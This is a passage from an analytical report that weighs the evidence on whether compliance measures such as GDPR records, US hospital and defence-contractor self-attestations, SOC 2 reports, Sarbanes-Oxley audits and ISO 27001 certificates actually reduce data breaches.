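The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion that covers the value of records. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 01/2025* (2025) says that records let an organisation prove its compliance afterwards and are also "a very useful means" of meeting other duties in the GDPR. This is plausible for some duties. A company can't delete a customer's data on request if it doesn't know which systems hold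 them, and a regulator investigating a complaint needs somewhere to start. But the claim is about meeting legal duties, and the opinion's summary cites no measured effect on harm.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* mentions in passing a finding by Zhuang and colleagues that firms improved their security after receiving information about their own vulnerabilities. This gives the regulators some indirect support. At least some firms are careless because they don't know about a problem, so a good inventory could help them too. The comparison isn't close, though, because those firms learned about their weaknesses from somebody else, whereas a record contains only what the firm already knows or bothers to find out.

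Research on employment suggests that some compliance measures work better than others. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and minorities in management, while making particular people or committees responsible for the problem did the most. If privacy works the same way, a data protection officer with real authority could do more good than the records the officer maintains. Nobody has run an equivalent study for the GDPR.

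### The plan to exempt smaller firms

The EU is about to remove the duty to keep records for many companies. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 staff unless their processing is likely to result in a high risk. Negotiators raised the threshold to 1,000. Their agreed text, in Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), keeps the duty for high-risk processing and for firms whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. These firms will need to record only those activities, so a maker of hearing aids might document its patient database but not its payroll.

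Firms will also no longer lose the exemption just because their processing is regular or involves sensitive data. The EDPB and EDPS thought that dropping these two conditions might matter more in practice than raising the headcount threshold. A firm will still have to assess the risk of its processing to find out whether it is exempt, so it will still do some of the thinking that a record requires.

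The Commission's evidence is mainly about cost. Its evaluations of the GDPR had already identified Article 30 as one of the more burdensome duties, according to Mondaq's *European Commission publishes proposals for simplification of the GDPR*. The *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) cites Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, which argues that EU regulation burdens small and mid-sized firms proportionally more than large ones. The Commission first estimated that the whole package, which also covers batteries and financial markets, among other things, would save businesses €400 million a year. It now estimates €380 million, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). Neither total separates out the saving from the GDPR change.

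The Commission estimated the saving from its proposal but not the harm that might result. The EDPB and EDPS supported the aim, but criticised the Commission for not assessing the proposal's consequences for fundamental rights, including data protection, and asked why 750 employees was the right threshold for a privacy law. The Commission can hardly be blamed for not giving a figure for the breaches that records prevent, since none exists, but without one nobody knows whether the saving would lead to more harm.

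The European Parliament adopted the package in late November 2026, with between 572 and 627 votes for each of its four texts. The package will take effect only after the Council, which represents the member states, formally adopts it (European Parliament Research, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

The exemption could finally let researchers study records separately from the rest of the law. It will change one duty for firms just below 1,000 staff and none for firms just above, so a researcher could compare the trend in breaches in the two groups. According to the Commission's working document, about 18,000 EU firms have 500 to 1,499 staff, which is enough to detect a large effect. A small effect would be harder to detect, especially if many exempt firms keep records anyway because customers ask for them.

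A separate bill may distort the measurement by changing how organisations report breaches around the same time. Member states agreed their negotiating position on it in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission's original draft would require firms to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. If that survives, recorded breaches will fall for reasons unrelated to security, and the percentage fall may differ between smaller and larger firms. Researchers would then need another outcome, such as insurance claims. The review that the Council of the EU text requires within five years will cover administrative burden and competitiveness, along with economic, social and environmental aspects "where appropriate", but the Commission is not specifically required to count breaches.

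## Self-attestation by hospitals and defence contractors

An organisation normally keeps a GDPR record in its own files until a regulator asks for it, whereas a self-attestation goes to somebody who acts on it. In two large American programmes, the recipient was the federal government, which paid hospitals and awarded defence contracts partly on what the organisations said about their own security. Researchers have linked the hospitals' statements to breaches, and government auditors have compared some contractors' promises with their actual systems.

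### What hospitals had to state

In 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law that included payments to hospitals and doctors for replacing paper files with electronic health records. These payments eventually exceeded $30 billion. To be paid, a hospital had to make "meaningful use" of its new system, a standard the government defined in three stages, and state on a government website that it had met a list of objectives. Most of the Stage 1 objectives concerned medical care, such as ordering medicines electronically.

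One objective concerned security. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a page in the software vendor SOAPware's manual, describes the version for doctors, who had to answer "yes" to having conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed security updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they found. Auditors could ask for the analysis later, but usually nobody checked it before the money was paid. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already required the same analysis, so the attestation mainly added a signature and a payment to an existing duty.

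Some of the statements were wrong. In 2017 the health department's inspector general checked payments to 100 doctors and found that 14 had not met the programme's requirements.

However, a breach doesn't prove that an attestation was false. A woman who had received two breach notices from Kettering Health System in Ohio sued it as a whistleblower, arguing that its attestation must have been false. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case (McNeil, 2016, *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation*). The ruling fits the wording of the attestation, since a hospital that says it has analysed its risks has not promised to prevent every breach.

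### What happened to breaches

The best study of the programme is Kwon and Johnson (2018), *Meaningful Healthcare Security*. They matched hospitals that had attested to Stage 1 with hospitals that had not, using a propensity score, which estimates how likely a hospital is to attest given its measurable characteristics. They used difference-in-differences to compare how breaches changed in the two groups. The results differed by type of breach.

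| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Internal and accidental, such as a lost laptop | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious, such as an employee stealing records | No link | No link |

The fall in external breaches is plausible, because a hospital that had neglected its updates had a reason to catch up before it signed, and up-to-date software is harder to break into. The gain then stopped growing, though it didn't necessarily disappear. It may have levelled off because the attestation accepted a risk analysis that the hospital had merely "reviewed", so the second year could involve much less work than the first.

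Reverse causation could produce the same pattern if some hospitals did a proper risk analysis because hackers had just got in. But the subsidy gave nearly every hospital a strong reason to attest, so recent breaches probably explain only a small part of the timing.

The rise in accidental breaches is harder to interpret, because it could be real or come from better detection. Staff who are learning a new system make mistakes, and one misdirected electronic file can expose far more patients than one misplaced folder. But electronic systems also log who opened which record, and a hospital that has just listed its laptops is more likely to notice when one goes missing. For example, a hospital might have 20 accidental breaches a year and notice 8. After attesting, it still has 20 but notices 14. A year later, better training has cut the true number to 10, and it notices 7. Its recorded breaches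 rise from 8 to 14 and then fall to 7, although the true number never rose.

If better logs fully explained the extra accidents, malicious breaches by staff should also have risen, because the same logs would show an employee reading files without a reason. Kwon and Johnson found no such rise. This is only weak evidence that the extra accidents were real, because malicious breaches are so rare that a study could easily miss a large change. Another dataset, covering thousands of American hospitals, has only 22 malicious breaches in 2012, including those by outsiders. Attestation would probably do little to prevent theft by staff anyway, since they mostly misuse access that they need for their jobs.

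A hospital that attested had both analysed its security risks and moved its patients' records onto computers, because the programme rewarded both, so the study estimates their combined effect.

### Electronic records and accidental breaches

Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?*, studied hospitals that were pursuing meaningful use, whether or not they had attested. They estimated that adopting electronic records made a breach about three times as likely, mostly because of accidents. Pursuing meaningful use had no significant effect on breaches overall, but it made accidental ones about 1.8 times as likely. Both increases were larger at larger hospitals.

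Only 30% of the hospitals pursuing meaningful use in these data had attested by 2012. The study therefore mostly describes hospitals partway through the change, which fits the short-term rise in accidents that Kwon and Johnson found.

The direction of Kim and Kwon's estimates is more reliable than their exact size. They used instrumental variables, including the share of hospitals in the same state that had adopted electronic records, to address selection. When they repeated the analysis with different subsets of these variables, the estimated multiple for electronic records ranged from 2.4 to 3.4 and was not statistically significant in one of the three versions.

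Recorded breaches rose from 38 in 2009 to 96 in 2010, just after a federal rule began requiring hospitals to report breaches of patient data. The analysis adjusts for year, which removes the rule's effect only if the rule increased reporting equally at hospitals with and without electronic records.

Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, objects that Kim and Kwon treat all electronic record systems alike. Marti found that hospitals using vulnerable products had more breaches, and that sharing a vendor with other large providers added to the risk, perhaps because an attacker who finds a way into one hospital can use it on the others. Hospitals mostly chose the same products as their purchasing group or the local market leader, and did not switch after a breach. A hospital could analyse its own risks honestly every year without affecting how many other hospitals run the same software.

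### Which hospitals benefit from complying

An average effect can hide the difference between a hospital that fixes its systems to be able to sign the attestation and one that just signs it. Earlier surveys by Kwon and Johnson suggest this difference matters.

*The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (2011) is based on telephone interviews with managers at 250 healthcare organisations, who rated their organisation's compliance with federal and state rules from one to seven and reported its breaches. The ratings had no significant association with breaches. Managers gave higher ratings where the organisation had policies for auditing, such as regular reviews of who had seen patient data. Organisations with policies for prevention, such as checking that patients are who they say they are, had fewer breaches, but almost every organisation had these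 policies, so this result depends on the few that didn't.

Breaches may also change how compliant managers think they are, so Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013) simultaneously estimated the effect of compliance on security and of breaches on compliance at 243 hospitals. Compliance significantly improved security at hospitals with immature security operations. At hospitals with well-developed operations, it had no effect on security, although a breach lowered compliance.

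This is what one would expect if rules work by making organisations do things they would otherwise have skipped. Hospitals with competent security teams have usually installed the updates already, but for others the legal checklist may be the only security plan they have. The evidence is only moderate, because the study measures compliance as managers perceived it and the sample is small once divided in two. But it suggests that a study made up mostly of well-run hospitals would underestimate how much attestation helps weak ones.

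In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested in security before anything had gone wrong had fewer failures afterwards, and that outside pressure to invest weakened this benefit. Hospitals may choose their investments less well when they are compelled to make them, or those that invest voluntarily may be better managed.

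Angst, Block and colleagues tested symbolic adoption more directly in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They compare such adoption to putting an alarm sticker in the window of a house with no alarm. They followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches, or roughly one a year for every 50 hospitals. They expected spending on security technology to reduce breaches, but by less in hospitals that had adopted the technology for show than in those that had built it into their daily work.

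A database does not show whether staff use a product properly, so the researchers used a statistical model that grouped hospitals by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years. They classified one of the two resulting groups as symbolic adopters. Hospitals in this group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or faith-based and to belong to small hospital chains. Security technology helped the other group, although the benefit took time to appear. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, buying more technology did not by itself reduce breaches.

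Angst and colleagues make a good case that the same purchase has different effects at different hospitals, but their evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason is weaker. Their model uses breaches to group the hospitals, and they then label the groups using organisational theory. A small, old hospital with a worsening record counts as a symbolic adopter whether its managers bought the software for show or couldn't afford anyone to run it. The two cases call for different remedies, since an outside check might embarrass managers at the first hospital into acting but would only confirm what managers at the second already know.

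### What happened when the Pentagon checked

Since the end of 2017 the US Defense Department has required contractors whose networks hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as designs and test results, to meet a list of 110 security requirements. The government's standards institute wrote the list, NIST SP 800-171. At first a contractor accepted this duty by signing the contract, and the department rarely checked compliance.

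In July 2019 the department's inspector general published an audit of a small group of contractors and reported that they did not consistently apply the required safeguards. The failures included weak passwords, logins without a second factor, and known but unfixed vulnerabilities. The auditors did not choose the companies at random, so their findings can't show how common these failures were. They recommended that the department start assessing contractors itself.

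In 2020 the US Department of Defense made contractors calculate a score and file it in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. Companies normally score themselves, and government assessors re-examine a minority. A low score did not automatically disqualify a company from contracts, so an honest contractor could report one along with a plan for improvement.

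The scores could be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a 313-point scale. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Justice Department. The department also accused the Georgia Institute of Technology of filing a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university settled for $875,000.

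Both cases began with whistleblowers, who come forward when something is badly wrong, so they show how inaccurate a self-assessment can be, but not how often self-assessments are inaccurate. They also show that a contractor may make a false claim by filing a score it knows to be wrong. As in the Kettering case, being hacked does not amount to making a false claim.

### The retreat from third-party certification

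The Pentagon responded to unreliable self-assessment with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which independent assessors would check many contractors before they could win certain work. The gap between contractors' claims and their practice was an important argument for CMMC, as was the theft of defence secrets by foreign governments. The 2020 rule that introduced CMMC into contracts cited the inspector general's audit as a reason, but the department had started work on CMMC before the audit came out. The scoring system only began later, so the wrong scores that became public can't have been the original cause of CMMC.

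The first phase of CMMC began in November 2025 and still relies heavily on self-assessment. Level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171 (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). To pass, a company needs at least 88 of the 110 points and must fix any remaining gaps within 180 days. The passing mark makes the score more useful to the buyer, but it also gives a company with 80 points a reason to overstate its score.

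The second phase of CMMC would have made independent assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026, according to Alspach's *CMMC: 5 Things To Watch Amid Pause On Upcoming Requirements* (2026). The department suspended it in July. Officials said the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work and cost small businesses over $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) counted only around 100 assessors, while the experts Host interviewed thought the programme needed thousands.

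For now the department relies on self-assessments and on checks by its own staff. It received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This support is weak evidence about security, because the respondents were largely the companies that would have paid for the assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, criticised CMMC for focusing too much on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair objection to any periodic certificate, but it applies at least as strongly to the remaining self-assessments.

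Katie Arrington, a former holder of the same office, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Two industry surveys give her some support. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that contractors have become more confident about their compliance, but their ability to prove it has not improved to match. The firms behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services, so they benefit if contractors worry about the gap. In late October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

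Neither side of this argument has shown how certification affects breaches. Inspections and settlements show that some contractors overstated their compliance with security requirements, but not whether this led to more breaches. The department is unusually well placed to study this, because it holds contractors' scores and requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It could compare incidents at contractors whose scores its assessors confirmed with incidents at those whose scores the assessors cut sharply. It would need to search both groups' networks instead of relying on their reports, because a company that is careless about its score is probably also slow to notice an intruder.

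## SOC 2 reports and audits of internal controls

An accountant must examine a supplier before it can get a SOC 2 report, whereas a defence contractor that scores its own security sends the result straight to its customer. The examination could reduce harm by finding faults that the supplier then fixes, or by giving customers a reason to avoid careless suppliers. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for SOC 2. The closest evidence comes from the audits that American law requires of listed companies' accounts.

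### How a SOC 2 engagement runs

The supplier decides which of its services the accountant will examine and which of five sets of criteria to apply. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. KPMG's *SOC2* advises suppliers to base the choice on what they have promised their customers.

The supplier then describes its system and lists the controls it believes meet the criteria. The criteria are broad, so it has a lot of freedom in choosing controls. One firm might promise to close a departing employee's accounts within a day, and another within two weeks. Both could get a clean report if the accountant considers each deadline reasonable and each firm meets its own.

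A Type 1 report covers only the design of a firm's controls on a single date, so a firm can get one for a procedure it introduced the week before. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

The accountant usually tests a control on a sample of cases, which catches widespread failures much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose 200 people left during the year and the firm forgot to close four of their accounts, any one of which might be enough for an attacker. An accountant who checks 25 of the 200 departures at random has a 58% chance of missing all four accounts. If the firm had forgotten 20 accounts, the chance of missing them all would be only 6%.

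The report lists each failure the accountant finds, called an exception. A few exceptions often leave the overall opinion unchanged, so a customer who reads only the opinion and not the test results can miss them. Some controls, such as a plan for responding to a break-in, operate only after a particular event. If no such event occurred, the accountant notes that the control could not be tested.

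| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who writes it | What a customer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accountant | Whether the accountant has serious reservations |
| Assertion | The supplier | That management vouches for the description and the controls |
| System description | The supplier | Which services, subcontractors and customer duties fall outside the audit |
| Controls, tests and results | The supplier lists the controls, the accountant writes the rest | Which controls failed, and how often |
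| Other information | The supplier | Management's explanations, which the accountant's opinion does not cover |

The system description matters because someone other than the audited company may be responsible for some of the most important controls. Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, gives the example of Capital One, an American bank that stores account balances on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon hires Ernst & Young to examine 92 of the service's controls so that its customers don't each have to send their own auditors. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from Capital One's part of that cloud through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. An audit of Amazon's controls would not have covered that setting, because customers are responsible for it.

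A SOC 2 report can also leave out subcontractors. A small software company that runs on Amazon's cloud will usually exclude Amazon's controls from its own report, so its customers also need to read Amazon's. HITRUST, which sells a rival certificate, points out that even a professionally prepared report can be inadequate if it omits subcontractors or covers a different service from the one the customer uses.

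SOC 2 reports take some effort to read. The accounting firm CBIZ reviewed 193 SOC reports for its 2024 benchmark. CBIZ's *The evolution of SOC reporting* found that more than a fifth of the SOC 2 reports listed over 150 security controls, up from 16% a year earlier. In *SOC for Cybersecurity SOC 2® for Service Organizations* (2024), a study of industry opinion, practitioners rated SOC 2 reports useful but wanted them simpler.

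### Why SOC 2 is hard to study

No published study appears to test whether suppliers with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches. One obstacle is that the reports are confidential and no public agency collects them. For *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, Schoenfeld (2024) had to gather data by hand, and found that 29% of S&P 500 companies had SOC audits of any type. Most of those companies did not mention their audits online.

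Even with a complete list, simply comparing companies with and without SOC audits would be misleading. Schoenfeld found that companies that handle other firms' data as part of their business were more likely to have a SOC audit, and such data also attracts thieves. About 62% of the technology companies in the index had one. The comparison would therefore partly be between cloud providers and manufacturers, which could make the audits look harmful.

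Schoenfeld estimates that SOC audits add about $900,000 a year to what a large company pays its auditors, or 3,000 hours of work at $300 an hour. In a summary of the research, Schoenfeld argues that the audits are worth at least this much, because rational managers would not pay more than an audit is worth to them. But much of that value may come from contracts that a company would lose without a report, and a company would pay just as much for a report that won customers but prevented no breaches. The 2020 paper notes that SOC audits don't guarantee against breaches and that audit firms typically aren't liable for them.

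### Better financial audits and fewer breaches

Financial auditors also look at computer security, because a company's accounts are unreliable if unauthorised people can alter the underlying data. They test who can access the relevant systems and how the company controls changes to them. Customer records often share a data centre or logins with those systems, so these audits may protect them too.

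Liu (2025) tested this idea in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*. All listed companies have a financial audit, so Liu examined whether better audits led to fewer breaches. Careful companies may choose better auditors, so the study used events that improved an auditor's work for reasons largely outside the client's control.

An earlier draft, Liu (2023), describes the size of the effects. Liu matched 1,214 publicly reported breaches to 524 listed American companies and used data on auditors from 2004 to 2016. About 1.2% of companies had a breach in a given year.

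Liu's draft used two events:

| Event | Clients compared | Fall in yearly chance of a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspection of the auditor by its regulator | Clients of inspected auditors and of auditors still awaiting inspection | 0.4 percentage points, or about 20% | Significant only at the 10% level, and the fall began a year early |
| Breach at another of the auditor's clients | Clients in other states and clients of auditors without this experience | 0.7 percentage points, or about 40% | No longer significant after adjusting for yearly changes in each state |

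The regulator in the inspection test is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of listed companies' auditors. Liu suggests that breaches fell early because companies expected tougher audits and tightened their controls, but something else may already have been reducing breaches at those companies. The timing also varied mainly among small audit firms, so the result may not apply to large ones. The published paper uses a more specific event, inspections that found faults in the auditor's IT work, so its estimate may differ from the draft's. According to a summary of the published version, clients of auditors who improved their IT testing were significantly less likely to have breaches.

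In the test of auditors' experience, Liu looked at clients in other states to rule out lessons that spread between neighbouring companies. The benefit took at least two years to appear, which is plausible if auditors have to train staff and revise their tests. An effect of 40% seems surprisingly large for a by-product of checking accounts, and the true effect is probably smaller, although detection bias could hide some of the benefit.

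Other research also suggests that auditors learn from breaches. Interviews for *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) suggest that auditors pay more attention to cyber risks at their other clients after one client is hacked. Chen, an accounting lecturer at Macquarie University, writes that companies whose auditors have this experience are less likely to be hacked later, especially if the auditor gives them a clean assessment. This is a correlation, but it fits Liu's result.

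Liu also interviewed 36 professionals, including 11 partners at accounting firms, about how audits might prevent breaches. They said that an auditor who finds a weakness in the financial system alerts the company to similar weaknesses elsewhere, and that the prospect of an audit gives managers a reason to maintain their controls. In a survey for Liu's dissertation, *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* (2020), 77% of auditors thought their tests helped to protect personal data, although they were judging their own profession.

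If these mechanisms are right, audits should help more at companies with integrated systems, with stronger audit committees or risk specialists on the board, or with good internal controls. Liu's estimates were larger for all three groups under both events. But only two of the six differences were significant even at the 10% level, so the evidence for the mechanisms is weak.

The result for companies with good controls seems to conflict with Kwon and Johnson's finding that compliance helped only hospitals with immature security operations. Both could be true if a checklist is enough to help a weak organisation, while an auditor's detailed findings are more useful to a company with staff who can act on them. But Liu's differences are too weak to support a firm conclusion.

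Liu's findings are the best evidence that outside checks on controls can reduce breaches, but they don't fully apply to SOC 2. They show that improving an audit helps, which doesn't establish that having one does. The improvement also came partly from a regulator that inspects auditors and can punish them, whereas firms that issue SOC 2 reports are mostly reviewed by other accounting firms. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver asks who is checking the reports that private companies use to win contracts. SOC 2 does have the advantage that the accountant examines the security of customers' data directly, rather than as a side effect of checking the accounts.

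### Adverse opinions and breaches

Another approach is to test whether auditors' opinions predict breaches. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, generates thousands of these opinions. Section 302 requires managers to report whether their company's controls over financial reporting are effective. Section 404 also requires a more thorough assessment, which at larger companies includes an outside auditor's opinion.

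Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, compared Sarbanes-Oxley reports with 213 breaches at 184 listed companies between 2005 and 2015. The section 404 opinion was adverse, meaning that the controls were ineffective, in every case of payment-card fraud and about a third of deliberate leaks by insiders. But it was favourable in 88% of cases of lost or stolen portable devices, and was a poor guide to hacking. The 100% figure is based on few cases, since the full list of breaches, which included those at unlisted organisations, contained only 12 card-fraud cases.

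An adverse opinion may also follow a breach instead of predicting it. For example, a company might discover in June that staff have been copying customers' card details. Its auditor, reporting after year-end, learns of the fraud and concludes that the controls were ineffective. A researcher who matches opinions and breaches by year might mistake that opinion for a warning that the company ignored.

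The pattern across types of breach fits this explanation. Card fraud affects payments, which feed into the accounts, so it gives the auditor a reason to reconsider. A stolen laptop usually has no bearing on the accounts, so the opinion stays favourable. For the laptop cases, Westland instead suggests that employees use portable devices to get around strict controls. Westland also recognises that auditors might cite weaknesses only after a breach, but concludes that weak controls probably contribute to breaches. To test whether audit opinions can warn of breaches, a study would need to use opinions issued beforehand.

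Westland also used a statistical model to estimate the relationship across a larger population. In this model, an adverse section 404 opinion raised the frequency of breaches by about 8.5%, while a managers' report that controls were effective reduced it by 2.88%. Westland concludes that the section 404 audits were about three times as informative as the managers' reports. This is consistent with an outside check adding information beyond self-attestation.

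Even so, an opinion this weakly related to breaches is of little use as a warning. By 2009 only about 2% of section 404 opinions were adverse. If the companies that received them have 8.5% more breaches than other companies, they account for about 2.2% of all breaches, and the others happen at companies with a favourable opinion.

### The allegations against Delve

An audit can't reduce harm if nobody carries it out. In late December 2025, an anonymous email told customers of the compliance start-up Delve that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been public, and claimed that the reports were fraudulent. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account by people at companies that had used the service, analysed copies of the files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2.

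One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical phrase about security policies appeared in 492. The repetition alone proves little, because companies that use the same compliance software start from the same templates, and many start-ups have similar systems.

The test results are more troubling, because only the accountant is supposed to write them. According to DeepDelver, some reports already contained the accountant's tests and conclusions before the customer supplied a description of its system. All 259 Type 2 reports also stated that certain controls could not be tested because the customer had had no security incidents, no significant changes in staff roles and no departing clients. That is very hard to believe, because if each company had a 5% chance of losing a client during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be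 less than two in a million.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the email made false claims and that their reports were valid. He blamed human error for exposing the spreadsheet and said the linked files were draft audit reports. If accountants later did the tests and replaced the standard text, the files would show only that the drafts were prepared carelessly. DeepDelver alleges that the accountants signed the reports without checking anything. The signed reports and the accountants' working papers could show which account is correct.

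DeepDelver also says that Delve's platform supplied ready-made board minutes, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks, all of which customers could accept with a few clicks. Delve allegedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a penetration test. Even if Delve kept none of the money, $6,000 would buy only 20 hours of an accountant's time at the $300 hourly rate Schoenfeld assumes. A start-up needs far less auditing than an S&P 500 company, but 20 hours is very little for two audits and a penetration test.

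TBPN Digest's *Anonymous Substack accuses Delve of fabricating SOC 2 and HIPAA compliance audits* reported on 20 March 2026 that there had been no formal investigation or enforcement action. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and a class action was filed. Neither the lawsuit nor the accountants' institute's inquiry into an unnamed vendor establishes that the allegations are true. If they are, the companies that relied on the reports may face the legal consequences, according to IANS.

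The Delve case suggests why fabricated SOC 2 reports could go unnoticed for a long time. A company normally sees only its own suppliers' reports, so before the leak nobody was in a position to notice that hundreds of reports shared the same text. The case can't show how common fabrication is, because it concerns one vendor, and DeepDelver says that nearly all of Delve's recent customers went through the same two audit firms. The leak also includes no data on breaches.

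Buyers' habits may have contributed too. DeepDelver's company found that many large customers accepted its report without looking at it. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly. Asking for the evidence behind the report gave these buyers some protection.

If the allegations are true, Delve's customers had SOC 2 reports but no real audits. Comparing their breaches with those of similar start-ups that had genuine audits could help to show whether the audits reduce breaches, which researchers have not yet studied. But at a breach rate of 2% a year, 494 companies would have only about ten breaches a year, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

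## ISO 27001 and South Korea's ISMS-P certificates

A SOC 2 report includes the accountant's tests and the exceptions found, so a careful customer can see what went wrong. An ISO 27001 certificate is usually a page or two long and shows only that an organisation passed for a named scope. But holders announce their certificates publicly, so researchers have been able to study ISO 27001 more than SOC 2.

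### How an ISO 27001 audit works

The organisation first chooses the scope of its certification. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen write in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that the scope can range from one local office to the entire corporation. Mirtsch (2023) notes in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* that organisations often certify only the IT department or a data centre, whereas quality management certificates often cover the whole organisation.

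The organisation then assesses the risks to the information within that scope. It lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how harmful each event would be, and compares the result with a threshold it has set itself. It can reduce a risk with new controls, stop the risky activity, pass the cost to an insurer or another party, or accept the risk.

The third step produces the statement of applicability. The organisation has to go through the 93 controls in the standard's annex, record which ones apply and give a reason for each one it leaves out. A firm that writes no software can reasonably leave out the controls on secure programming. The auditor can object if a reason contradicts the risk assessment. But the firm also decides how strict each control is. For instance, the standard calls for managing software vulnerabilities but sets no deadline for fixing them.

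After an internal audit, the certification body audits the organisation in two stages, first reviewing its documents and then checking whether people and systems follow them. An organisation that passes gets a certificate that usually lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and a full recertification audit follows at the end of the three years. First-time certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000, according to the research that Özmen and colleagues review.

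An honest firm can go through all of this and still have a serious weakness. Suppose that a firm has an old file server, full of customer records, that nobody has updated for years:

| Step | How the old server could escape attention |
|---|---|
| Scope | It belongs to the sales department, and the firm certifies only its data centre |
| Risk assessment | Nobody remembers that it exists, or the firm rates an attack on it as unlikely |
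| Statement of applicability | The firm includes the control on updates but gives itself a year to install them |
| Document review | The server isn't in any document |
| Main audit | The auditor samples ten other servers |
| Surveillance | This year's visit concentrates on staff training and suppliers |

Scope comes first in the table because it limits everything after it. If the certificate covers only the data centre, even an excellent auditor has no reason to look in the sales department. Customers can check the scope if they see the certificate, but often they don't see it. In 2025, Özmen and colleagues looked at the websites of 97 very large technology and telecommunications firms in Finland and found that 35 held an ISO 27001 certificate and 18 of those had published it.

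### Share prices, profits and opinions

Most research on the effects of ISO 27001 concerns money or managers' opinions. Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023), includes a systematic literature review in which only about a quarter of the papers mentioned outcomes, and only half of those provided empirical evidence. Of the three papers that focused on the standard's impact, two measured share prices and the third was theoretical.

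Deane, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, studied 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certification. They compared each company's actual share returns with an estimate based on the wider market's movement. The difference, called an abnormal return, was positive and statistically significant on average.

By contrast, *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) analysed 76 certifications between 2001 and 2018 and found significant negative abnormal returns. Two smaller studies summarised by Özmen and colleagues, one of 32 American companies and one of 25 European and American companies, found no significant effect or no evidence of a benefit. Over a longer period, Podrecca followed 143 US-listed companies and found that certification was associated with higher profitability and labour productivity.

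Even if share prices did reliably rise, it would be weak evidence that certificates prevent breaches. IBM's 2024 estimate of the average cost of a data breach, which Özmen and colleagues cite, is $4.88 million, and in Liu's data on listed American companies the yearly chance of a publicly reported breach was about 1.2%. A certificate that prevented every breach would therefore save a company about $59,000 a year on average. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth about $590,000 today, or 0.06% of the value of a $1 billion company. If that company's shares rose by 0.5%, or $5 million, investors would probably be thinking mostly of new contracts. This comparison is rough because very large breaches cost far more than the average, but the rise would be more than eight times the estimated savings.

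Investors may also be more forgiving of a data breach at a certified company, so a certificate could benefit a company without improving its security. In an online experiment with 202 participants, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* found that a certificate from an independent body softened investors' reaction to a breach.

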